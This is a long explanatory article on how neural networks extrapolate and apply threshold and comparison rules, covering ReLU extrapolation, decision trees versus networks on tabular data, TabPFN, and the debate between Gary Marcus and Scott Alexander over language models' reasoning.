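Each hidden unit bends the curve at one point, x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. Past the last of these bends, every unit stays either on or off, so f is a straight line whose slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. Xu and colleagues proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that a ReLU network trained by gradient descent quickly approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. They also proved that such a network can learn a linear target and continue it correctly if the training examples are diverse enough. The proofs use the mathematics of extremely wide networks.

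A straight-line continuation is wrong for most curves. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on f(x) = x² for x from −3 to 3. The curve's slope at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along 6x − 9. At 6 that line gives 27 instead of 36, and at 100 it gives 591 instead of 10,000. A network of sigmoid units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. One with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, gave about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000. A ReLU network reproduced |x| almost perfectly, because that function consists of two straight lines that meet inside the training range.

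Engineers meet the same problem in practice. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes three networks trained on two years of data to predict how soil settles under a load (consolidation). All three fitted those two years to within 2 or 3 millimetres. When the predictions were extended to ten years, the ReLU network predicted that settlement would keep growing steadily, the sigmoid and tanh networks predicted that it would level off, and all three were wrong.

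Fitting the training data more closely would not have helped them, because the examples do not determine how the curve continues outside the training range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with sin(x) and a polynomial that approximates it, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. Between −π and π the two never differ by more than 0.007, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. A learner can choose between them only through its inductive bias, and a ReLU network's bias favours straight lines.

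A network can still apply a fixed cut-off on one number despite this bias. Suppose it has learned "yes if the number is above 5" from numbers between 0 and 100. For larger numbers, its score only has to stay above zero, so a flat or rising line is enough. Numbers further beyond the training range are also further from the cut-off. An interval rule is equally safe if both of its cut-offs fall inside the training range.

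A network can still get a threshold rule wrong far outside its training range. If the score is 8 at x = 100 and falls by 0.01 for each further unit of x, it reaches zero at 900, and the network answers no for every larger number. This can happen in a network with many bends, but not in a single unit with a positive weight. Layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a layer, makes it less likely. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such step anywhere in a very wide network keeps its average output within fixed limits, however far the input is from the data. In their experiments, the outputs quickly levelled off outside the training range. That suits a threshold rule, whose answer stays constant there, but the outputs also levelled off, wrongly, when the target was a straight line.

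A network whose output levels off can also fail on a threshold rule. Kang and colleagues, whose work Rocha and colleagues discuss, found that networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often drift towards a constant output as their inputs become less like the training data. That constant is the fixed output that would give the lowest average loss in training. If most training examples were labelled "no", the network could then label a very large number "no" as well.

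Comparing two numbers is different because the dividing line, x₁ = x₂, never ends. The pairs (7, 6), (7,000, 6,999) and (7 million, 6,999,999) are all one step from it, so a test pair can be extremely far from the training examples and still be as close to the line as any of them. Faber and Wattenhofer chose only test pairs of this kind.

### A network that learned from single digits

Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang (2023), in *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Robust Generalization*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Their network had two inputs for the numbers, no hidden units, and two sigmoid output units for "left is larger" and "right is larger". They trained it on the 72 pairs of different integers from 1 to 9, which it learned in about ten passes. Over 20 networks, the average accuracy was 97 percent on two-digit numbers, 96 percent on three-digit numbers and 93 percent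 on four-digit numbers. It was 90 percent on the negative numbers from −1 to −9 and 99.9 percent on decimals from 1.5 to 9.5, nearly all of which lie inside the training range. Shultz and colleagues presented this as an exception to the claim that neural networks need enormous amounts of training and still generalise badly.

Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang (2022), in *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization*, an earlier version of the paper, explain the success geometrically. Training on single digits is enough to build the line x₁ = x₂, and comparing larger numbers only means moving further up that line. This explanation would be complete if the network had learned exactly that line. But in the network whose weights they print, the unit for "left is larger" has a weight of 1.4 on the left number and −1.22 on the right. The weights sum to 0.18, which is close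 to zero, as their analysis predicts, but far larger than the 0.001 mismatch in the example above.

Ignoring the bias, this unit answers yes whenever the left number is more than 87 percent of the right one. It is wrong when the left number is between 87 and 100 percent of the right one, which happens in about 8 percent of random four-digit pairs. It would therefore be right about 92 percent of the time, close to the networks' average of 93 percent.

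The same unit would do very badly on Faber and Wattenhofer's test. Its score for n compared with n + k is 0.18n − 1.22k, which at n = 100 is positive for all 11 pairs. The unit therefore gets only 5 of them right, whereas Faber and Wattenhofer's networks got all 11. The accuracy of the unit with the weight of 0.999 drops sharply on their test at 10,000, but that unit would be wrong on fewer than one random four-digit pair in a thousand.

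The choice of test pairs explains most of the disagreement. Shultz and colleagues drew their multi-digit pairs at random, and two random four-digit numbers are usually thousands apart. Faber and Wattenhofer's pairs were never more than 5 apart. Having no hidden units also helped Shultz's networks, because a saturated output unit still gives an answer that depends on the two numbers, while a saturated hidden layer may not. But neither group ran the other's test, so we can only guess how much the hidden units matter.

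The bias helps explain the weaker result on negative numbers. It has to be about −0.9 to offset the mismatch for the digits 1 to 9, which is 0.18 × 5 in the middle of the range. For −4 and −5 the mismatch has the opposite sign, so the bias adds to it. The score is −5.6 + 6.1 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the unit fails to classify −4 as larger.

Shultz and colleagues were modelling people, so the network's errors on close pairs are an advantage. In a 1967 experiment by Moyer and Landauer, Stanford students took longer to choose the larger of two digits, and made slightly more mistakes, when the digits were close together. Later studies found that the ratio matters too, so 8 against 9 is harder than 2 against 3. The network shows both effects. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that comparisons read from language models' internal states are also least accurate for close numbers.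 But people can also compare numbers such as 10,002 and 10,003 digit by digit, and then the size of the numbers hardly matters.

Networks that work on digits can handle numbers much larger than those they were trained on, but random tests can make them look more reliable than they are, too. The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2015, learned binary multiplication from examples and made no errors on random samples of numbers up to 2,000 bits long. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports that Price and colleagues later found failures on symmetric inputs and on sums with long carries, like 9,999 + 1, where the carry passes through every digit. A decimal version that multiplied 100-digit numbers with more than 99 percent accuracy had similar failures. Random tests seldom include long carries, just as they seldom include close pairs.

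## Why do decision trees handle cut-offs in tables so well?

For tables like the forty-column loan example, where only income matters, most practitioners long preferred decision trees to neural networks.

### Building a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one column with one cut-off. The usual algorithm for building one goes through every column and tries every cut-off halfway between two neighbouring values. It keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups of rows least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity,

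2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of yes answers in a group. It is 0 when all the answers in the group agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group.

Suppose six applicants have incomes of 18, 24, 31, 42, 55 and 70 thousand, and only the last three got a loan. Their ages are 52, 29, 41, 35, 60 and 33. An income cut-off of 36.5 thousand leaves two groups, each with an impurity of 0. The best age cut-off leaves an average impurity of 0.4, so the algorithm chooses income and stops. With 1,000 rows and forty columns, it compares at most 39,960 tests at each split, which takes a computer very little time.

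A threshold rule is a tree with one test, and an interval rule is a tree with two. The tree places the cut-off between the two nearest examples, as a well-trained unit does, and the other thirty-nine columns don't affect the answer. An ordinary network mixes all forty columns in its first layer, and training has to undo the mixing.

Trees are much worse at comparing two columns. Each test uses only one column, so a tree approximates the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ with a staircase of small cut-offs, all inside the training range. A tree trained on Faber and Wattenhofer's pairs of numbers from −10 to 9 would therefore give (100, 99) and (99, 100) the same answer, while their ordinary networks compared numbers of that size correctly.

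A single tree that keeps splitting until every group is pure also memorises errors in the data, so practitioners combine many trees. A random forest averages the predictions of trees built from different random samples of the rows and columns. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the mistakes of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular gradient-boosting programs.

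### A contest on 45 tables

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree ensembles with four neural networks on 45 tables from many fields. Two of the networks were plain, and two were transformers adapted to tables. Each table had at least about 3,000 rows, and training sets were limited to 10,000 rows. Grinsztajn and colleagues left out tables on which a simple linear model did nearly as well as stronger models, because those tables would show little difference between the methods.

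Every learning algorithm has settings the designer must choose, such as the learning rate or the depth of the trees. To be fair to the networks, the comparison covered about 400 random combinations of settings per table, using 20,000 hours of computing in total. The trees did better whether the search was short or long. Most of the gap remained on tables with only numerical columns, so non-numerical columns, such as a person's occupation, were not the main cause of the networks' difficulties, although many people had blamed them.

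The gap seemed to depend on the number of rows, as the networks usually came closer to the trees on the few tables large enough for a training set of 50,000. To find out why the trees were ahead, Grinsztajn and colleagues changed the tables in ways that should help one kind of learner or harm the other.

### Smoothing the labels

They began by blurring the training labels. Each row's label became a weighted average of all the labels, with similar rows counting for more:

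smoothed label of row i = Σⱼ K(i, j) × yⱼ / Σⱼ K(i, j)

Here K(i, j) is large when rows i and j are alike. If a row labelled 1 has two neighbours labelled 0, and each neighbour counts 0.6 as much as the row itself, its new label is 1/2.2, or about 0.45, which is closer to 0 than to 1.

Even slight blurring of the labels markedly reduced the trees' accuracy on the test rows but barely affected the networks, probably because it removed abrupt changes that the trees had learned and the networks had missed. In a table of electricity data, for example, a random forest learned irregular patterns in the date column that a network did not. Using the two most important columns and default settings, the forest was right on 85 percent of test rows and the network on 80 percent. Grinsztajn and colleagues say that a network can learn such patterns with better settings, but that such settings are hard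 to find.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) had already measured this tendency in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on the sum of ten sine waves, which ranged from 5 to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. This is partly because fast changes in the output require large weights, which gradient descent builds up gradually. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found the same bias in modern image classifiers in *Spectral Bias in Practice*.

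A threshold rule is an abrupt change, so one might expect this bias to be fatal to it. But consider a step at 0.5, with the output −1 below it and +1 above. As a sum of waves, it is

f(z) = −(4/π) × [sin(2πz) + sin(6πz)/3 + sin(10πz)/5 + …]

The slowest wave is negative below 0.5 and positive above it, so a network that had learned only this wave would already classify inputs correctly on both sides. The faster waves would only make the jump steeper.

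A narrow interval is much harder for a network than a single cut-off. Suppose the correct output is 1 between 0.49 and 0.51 and 0 elsewhere. If a network has learned only the waves with up to five cycles, its output peaks at 0.22, so it classifies every input as 0. The peak passes 0.5 only once the network has learned the waves with up to 13 cycles. A tree needs two tests, if some training rows fall inside the interval. Real networks do not learn waves in such strict order, but the example shows why their bias towards slow changes makes rules with several close cut-offs harder to learn and does little harm to a rule with one.

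The same bias protects networks from some kinds of error in the data. Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the labels of handwritten digits as artificial noise. Slow waves worsened the network's performance on new digits. With fast waves, the network learned the true labels first and the noise later, so stopping training early gave good results.

### Columns that carry no information

Tables often contain irrelevant columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues ranked columns by importance and found that removing up to half of the columns, least important first, hardly changed the accuracy of gradient-boosted trees. Trees trained on only the removed columns did poorly.

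Small leftover weights on irrelevant columns can cause many errors. Suppose the forty columns vary independently, each is scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the right answer is yes when income is above average. If the values follow a bell curve, a unit with a weight of 1 on income and 0.05 on each of the other columns gives the wrong answer for about one applicant in ten, because the other columns together add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √39, or about 0.31.

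The performance gap between plain networks and trees narrowed when Grinsztajn and colleagues removed unimportant columns from the tables, and widened when they added columns of random numbers. One of the transformers, the FT-Transformer, was less sensitive to the extra columns. It turns each column into a separate list of numbers before mixing the columns. Sensitivity to useless columns is therefore a weakness of plain networks more than of networks in general.

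### Rotating the table

A plain network has no built-in reason to treat the original columns as special. Take two columns, x₁ and x₂, and replace them with two mixtures:

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

Rotating the features x₁ and x₂ by 45 degrees to get new features u and v keeps all the information and all the distances between rows, but the rule x₁ > 5 becomes u − v > 7.07. A single neural-network unit represents the new rule as easily as the old one, with weights of 1 and −1. A decision tree that splits on one feature at a time now has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits.

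Grinsztajn and colleagues applied random rotations to whole tables, in both the training and test rows. The plain network they tested did as well as before, but the trees lost so much accuracy that they fell behind the networks. The FT-Transformer also fell behind the plain network. The trees' advantage thus depended on keeping the columns people had chosen, such as age or weight, each of which has its own meaning.

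Rotation also helps explain the trouble with useless columns. If a learner does equally well on a rotated table, it cannot be using the fact that the information comes in separate columns, and must work out from the examples which directions matter. As Grinsztajn and colleagues note, Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that the number of examples such a learner needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. The theorem of Brugiapaglia and colleagues about identical letters depends on the same kind of symmetry, though in that case it prevented a network from learning a rule at all, rather than increasing the number of examples needed.

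### Do trees still lead?

In 2025 Erickson, Purucker and colleagues introduced *TabArena*, a comparison that they update as new models appear. They checked 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training rows. They trained about 25 million model instances and ranked 16 kinds of model by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91 percent.

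In tests by Erickson and colleagues, CatBoost came first with tuning alone. When they also combined several differently tuned versions of each model, TabM, a neural network, came first, followed by LightGBM and another network, RealMLP. They called the contest between trees and networks a "false dichotomy" because combining both kinds beat using either alone.

A newer type of network had meanwhile taken the lead on small tables. TabPFN is a transformer trained in advance on artificial tables. A program generates each table from a random web of causes and effects, in which some columns determine others. The first version learned from about 10 million of these tables, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024). During training, the transformer receives some rows of each table with their answers and has to predict the answers for the remaining rows. When a user supplies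 a real table, the weights stay fixed, and the transformer reads the training rows as part of its input and predicts the answers for the new rows. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The first version handled up to 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the September 2026 version, which handles a million. The report from Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, gives these Elo scores on TabArena, with the older models tuned and combined:

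| Model | Type | All 51 tables | 36 tables with up to 10,000 rows | 15 tables with 10,000 to 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained network | 1866 | 1796 | 2293 |
| RealMLP | ordinary network | 1474 | 1455 | 1608 |
| LightGBM | trees | 1404 | 1372 | 1572 |
| CatBoost | trees | 1394 | 1349 | 1600 |
| XGBoost | trees | 1352 | 1311 | 1534 |

TabPFN-3.5 led LightGBM by 462 points across all the tables, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 93 percent. It also needed no tuning.

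TabArena covers only tables whose test rows come from the same source as the training rows. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 142 data sets, including some whose test rows come from a later period than the training rows or from a group missing from training, such as a new hospital. At least one pretrained network matched or beat the best of the other models on 70 percent of the data sets. The pretrained networks did worst on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on tables with new groups. After allowing for these two properties, no other property made a significant difference.

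Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on the same benchmark, but that tuned ordinary networks remain ahead on large tables and on data from later periods or new groups. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older models on new groups and later periods. Trees still do best on some tables, but on average they no longer lead at any table size.

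### Learning a preference from other tables

Grinsztajn and colleagues attributed the trees' success to their inductive bias, and the pretrained networks show that a network can acquire a similar bias from data. *MITRA* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by training the same transformer on different kinds of artificial tables. One kind was generated from webs of causes and effects, like TabPFN's, and another from decision trees, so its answers changed abruptly at cut-offs on single columns.

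Zhang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, roughly the chance that a model ranks a random yes case above a random no case. Guessing gives 0.5. On new tables generated by decision trees, the transformer trained on cause-and-effect tables scored 0.876 and the one trained on tree tables scored 0.951. Only the training tables differed, so the difference in training explains the better handling of cut-offs. On real tables, the transformer trained on cause-and-effect tables did better, scoring 0.857 to the other's 0.839, which suggests that real tables contain more than sharp cut-offs. The researchers got their best results by training on a mix of both kinds.

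den Breejen, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers*, had found something similar with tables generated by forests. These tables were unrealistic but had complicated boundaries between the classes. A transformer pretrained on them did worse than TabPFN when used directly. After further training on the real table in question, it beat TabPFN on some of them.

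A network can hardly learn from a single table of 10,000 rows that columns usually matter one at a time, so the tree's algorithm has a large advantage there. A network can learn this from millions of tables, and designers have also changed the networks themselves. TabPFN-3.5 passes each value through sine and cosine waves of many frequencies, which makes small differences easier to detect. It also takes each value's rank within its column as an input. Replacing incomes with their logarithms changes neither the ranks nor the groups into which a tree sorts its training rows. Both changes to the network address weaknesses that Grinsztajn and colleagues had identified, but Prior Labs does not report how much of the improvement comes from them and how much from better artificial tables.

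It is also unclear whether these networks learn rules in Marcus's sense. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares 88 models, each pretrained on a single table. The models that did well on new tables were the ones good at finding relevant rows among the examples and using their labels, which is closer to looking up similar cases than to applying a rule. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* reports that in six pretrained models, early layers rely on similar examples, while deeper layers behave more as if they followed a rule. Models with similar accuracy differed considerably in this respect.

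McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, gave the first version of TabPFN the smallest possible threshold problem, with one example at −1 and an example of the other class at +1. Its predictions correctly switched class between the two points, but they became less certain further out on either side. A sigmoid unit trained on the same two examples becomes more certain further out, as would a person who had concluded that the class depends on whether the number is above 0.

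## Do language models now make the inferences Marcus named?

Like TabPFN, language models can learn from their input without changing their weights, but their input is ordinary text instead of a table's labelled rows. A language model is a transformer trained on a very large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). After training, it continues a prompt (the text a user types in) one token at a time.

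In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning "has little to offer such problems" as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether the carrot or the pin has the hole when you stick a pin in a carrot. He also made a claim that went out of date sooner, that deep learning "lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition", which is how people learn a made-up word like "schmister".

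### A definition in the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. They gave it definitions of made-up words and had it write a sentence with each. For example, they told it that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing farduddles. It made the word plural and used it in a suitable scene, without any change to its weights.

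A transformer can do this because of a step called attention, which lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. The network uses learned weights to compute a query q for the current position, and a key k and a value v for every position it can draw on. It then calculates

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

where d is the length of a key. The score sⱼ is high when the key at position j matches the query, and aⱼ is the share of the output that comes from that position.

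Suppose a prompt contains a definition of "schmister", gives the age of Mia's sister as 14, and ends with the question of whether she is a schmister. The model processes text from left to right, so its representation of the first "schmister" contains no information about the definition that follows. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe how small transformers overcome this. One layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. In a later layer, the query from the second "schmister" matches any token whose record contains "schmister", which here is the token where the definition begins. If that token scores 5 and nineteen others score 0, it receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or 89 percent, of the attention.

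The same weights compute the query and the record for every word, so the match works even for a word that never occurred in training. In Marcus's network, "blicket" had its own output unit, which had learned to stay at 0. A language model has no unit for "schmister" and builds the word from familiar pieces, much as Hadley suggested for "blicket" in 2001. Olsson and colleagues found that small models acquire this matching ability early in training, at the same time as they become much better at using earlier text. For large models, their evidence is mostly that the two changes happen together.

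The definition in the prompt also gives both cut-offs, so the model doesn't need examples to learn them and only has to compare 14 with two numbers. But it learned to read definitions from an enormous amount of text, so Marcus's comparison with infants who learn a pattern in two minutes still holds for its training as a whole.

Models can cope with many unfamiliar words at once. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in texts with random nonsense. Given "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", a model recovered "He dragged a spare chair". Nothing in those five words suggests a chair, so the model presumably relied on the surrounding text and its knowledge of what usually happens in such scenes.

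### Salads, carrots and dining tables

The questions about the princes, the salad and the carrot have been in print since 2015, so a correct answer from a current model would prove little. Marcus's 2020 prompts give a better record because other people ran them on successive models and published the answers. They call for the same kinds of knowledge. In one, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and the model has to work out how to get it into the living room. Like the question about the princes, this requires comparing sizes, and it helps to know that table legs can come off.

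Marcus wrote the first set in January 2020 for GPT-2. Given a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also completed a sentence about someone who grew up in Hamburg by saying they spoke fluent English. Marcus published the second set with Davis that August, after GPT-3 appeared. To get a dining table through a doorway, GPT-3 suggested removing the door and cutting it in half with a table saw. Given a story about someone with a bad cold who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

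Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran both sets on a newer version of GPT-3 in *My Bet* (2022). The model gave the total as three trophies, had the person from Hamburg speak German, and took the legs off the table. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks, and scored four and a half out of six on the second set. It still had trouble with a conversation about buying Jack a top. A 2023 forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, reports that GPT-4 answered all fifteen correctly.

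Readers of that post objected that the prompts were famous by then and were very likely in GPT-4's training data. One reader had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that web pages containing the prompts mostly quote GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying them would have made GPT-4 worse. The objection is much weaker if OpenAI didn't write special training examples, but nobody outside the company could check that. Alexander had also tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts and got the same results.

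Marcus and Davis chose prompts that a particular model had failed. Language models pick their words partly at random, so some of those failures were bad luck, and any other model of equal ability would get some of the prompts right. Two rounds of this selection make the progress look a little larger than it was, but luck cannot explain a score of fifteen out of fifteen.

Another of Marcus's examples for GPT-2 combined a universal rule, that everyone in Springfield loves Susan, with the fact that Peter lives in Springfield. In a 2025 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader showed him a newer model's answer, which included the conclusion that Peter loves Susan and the rule in logical notation, with a variable x for any person. Marcus replied that public examples that a company can train on are not a good test of broad abilities.

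### Tests with human scores

Researchers had built larger tests to avoid arguing about single prompts. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out in 2012, consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. People find this easy to work out, and it again requires comparing two sizes without numbers.

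By 2019, language models with some extra training on problems of this type solved more than 90 percent of them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which Marcus co-wrote, reports this result and discusses how well such substitute tasks can measure intelligence.

WinoGrande, the 2019 successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge, has about 44,000 problems. Its designers filtered out many that simple word associations could solve. HellaSwag, from the same year, asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. A program selected the wrong options, keeping only those that other programs mistook for the right one.

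SimpleBench is a newer set of questions that need little specialist knowledge but contain traps. In one, Beth puts four ice cubes into a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth, an average of five per minute. The solver has to say how many whole ice cubes are left. The arithmetic gives 11 for the third minute, but the answer is zero because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg. ARC-AGI-2 uses no words. A solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

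| Test | People | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 47.3% (BERT, 2019) | 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| WinoGrande | 94% | 79.1% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 87.5% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | 41.7% (o1-preview, 2024) | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | under 5% (2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2026) |

The human figures are not all comparable. Those for WinoGrande and HellaSwag combine several people's answers, which removes careless mistakes, and the SimpleBench figure comes from only nine people. Of the four benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 is closest to Marcus's theme of learning a rule from a few examples. He cited poor performance on it as evidence for his view in July 2025, seven months before the result in the table.

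### Names, numbers and irrelevant clauses

The best-known study supporting Marcus is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from Apple. It draws on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems that developers had long used to compare models. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. A system that had learned how to solve a problem should do equally well on every version of it.

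Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of 100 to the next. The effect was small for the strongest models, such as GPT-4o, which scored 95 percent on the original problems and averaged 94.9 percent on the new ones.

A second change lowered accuracy much more. The researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems like this, GPT-4o scored 63 percent and o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning first, scored 77 percent. The weakest models lost up to 65 percent of their accuracy.

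Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, criticised the first half of the study. A model that gets 95 percent of such problems right will not score exactly 95 on every set of 100. The standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 2.2

so swings of four points either way are ordinary chance and don't show that a model has memorised anything. They also pointed out that the templates often produced larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder. Neither criticism explains a fall of more than 30 points from one added clause. The study did not give the kiwi problems to people, some of whom would surely subtract five too, though probably not a third of them.

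The next generation of models, trained to reason step by step, had the same weakness. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used a program to search for irrelevant sentences that would mislead such models, including DeepSeek R1. Adding the remark that cats sleep most of their lives to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The models were still right most of the time, and the sentences were selected for this effect, so the result measures vulnerability more than everyday performance. It also dates from early 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger at mathematics. However, GPT-5.5's trouble copying repetitive strings suggests that a change that looks trivial to a person can still cause errors.

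### Which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9?

In the summer of 2024, people noticed that several leading chatbots ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The task uses the comparison rule from the earlier sections, but the numbers are well inside any model's training range, so the almost-cancelling weights and saturated units of small networks can't have caused the error.

A language model receives 9.11 as tokens, typically "9", "." and "11", rather than as a quantity. The 11 is larger than the final 9 in 9.9. In many texts, 9.11 also does come after 9.9, because version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, and section 9.11 of a book follows section 9.9. Decimals and version numbers look identical but follow different rules, and a person chooses the rule by noticing what kind of question it is.

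The research group Transluce (2024) examined this confusion in Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. Comparing numbers like these activated units that respond to dates such as September 11 and to Bible verses, which also follow the version-number rule. Turning such units off clearly improved the model's accuracy. This suggests that the model had learned how to compare decimals but gave too much weight to a competing rule.

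*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, supports the same conclusion. It tested smaller open models on pairs of numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear classifier picked the larger number more than 90 percent of the time from the model's internal state just after the two numbers. When asked directly, the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time. They had the information needed to apply the threshold but often failed to use it in their answers.

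### The dispute with Alexander

Since 2022, Marcus has mainly argued that scaling, or making networks and their training data larger, will not by itself solve reasoning or hallucinations, which are confident false statements. He repeated this claim in the 2025 discussion. He thinks larger models get better at any given example because they have seen more of how people use words, but they still lack a model of the world. After Alexander's post, he offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day.

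Alexander declined, because he expected them to succeed. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, also from June 2022, he argued that such failures do not show where scaling will stop. GPT-2 had about a billion weights and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He estimated that the human brain has the equivalent of a hundred trillion, though he called the estimate irresponsible. He thought that if the larger of two small systems reasons better, it is odd to conclude that a still larger one cannot reason well. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had never claimed to have proof. He said that the scaling hypothesis had received an unusually large budget, and that its failures were evidence a scientist should weigh.

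Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. She scored 73 percent and GPT-3 scored 63, which matches the strict count of nine and a half out of fifteen. He asked whether the child had a world model. He thinks people also start with pattern-matching and build logic out of it, so they differ from language models only in degree. One child and fifteen questions are weak evidence, but the example gives some reason to doubt that a silly mistake reveals a missing faculty, since children make silly mistakes and then grow out of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker sided with Marcus and doubted that even astronomical amounts of training data could more than partly make up for the lack of a world model.

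In 2022 Alexander made a separate $100 bet with a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 an image generator would get at least three of five difficult scenes right, with ten attempts at each. One scene was a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, and early programs tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The best program of June 2022 got none of the scenes right. Independent judges accepted one scene that September and two in January 2024. In June 2025 ChatGPT 4o drew all five correctly on the first try, and Alexander declared in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that AI had mastered this kind of composition.

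Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that success on five published prompts showed a general ability. He asked the same program for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported that the program failed on a scene with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compared it to a person who hears a long instruction once and cannot remember all of it. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models.

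Marcus explains the principle behind the prediction most fully in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*. He writes that neural networks are bad at outliers, meaning cases far from their training examples, and traces this point to his experiments of the 1990s. His example is a car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. According to an engineer he quotes, the driving system had not been trained on pictures of one and could not identify it. A person would apply the rule that one should not drive into big things.

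This explanation worked well for the copying network because Marcus could say in advance that all the odd numbers lay outside the training space. Nobody can do that for a model trained on a large part of the internet. If it solves a problem, one can always say that the problem was close to something in its training, and if it fails, that the problem was an outlier. To make the principle testable, someone would have to measure a problem's distance from the training data first and predict failures from it. Marcus is right that companies make this harder by keeping their training data secret. But without that data, he can't know that a particular failure comes from distance either, and the 9.11 failure probably didn't.

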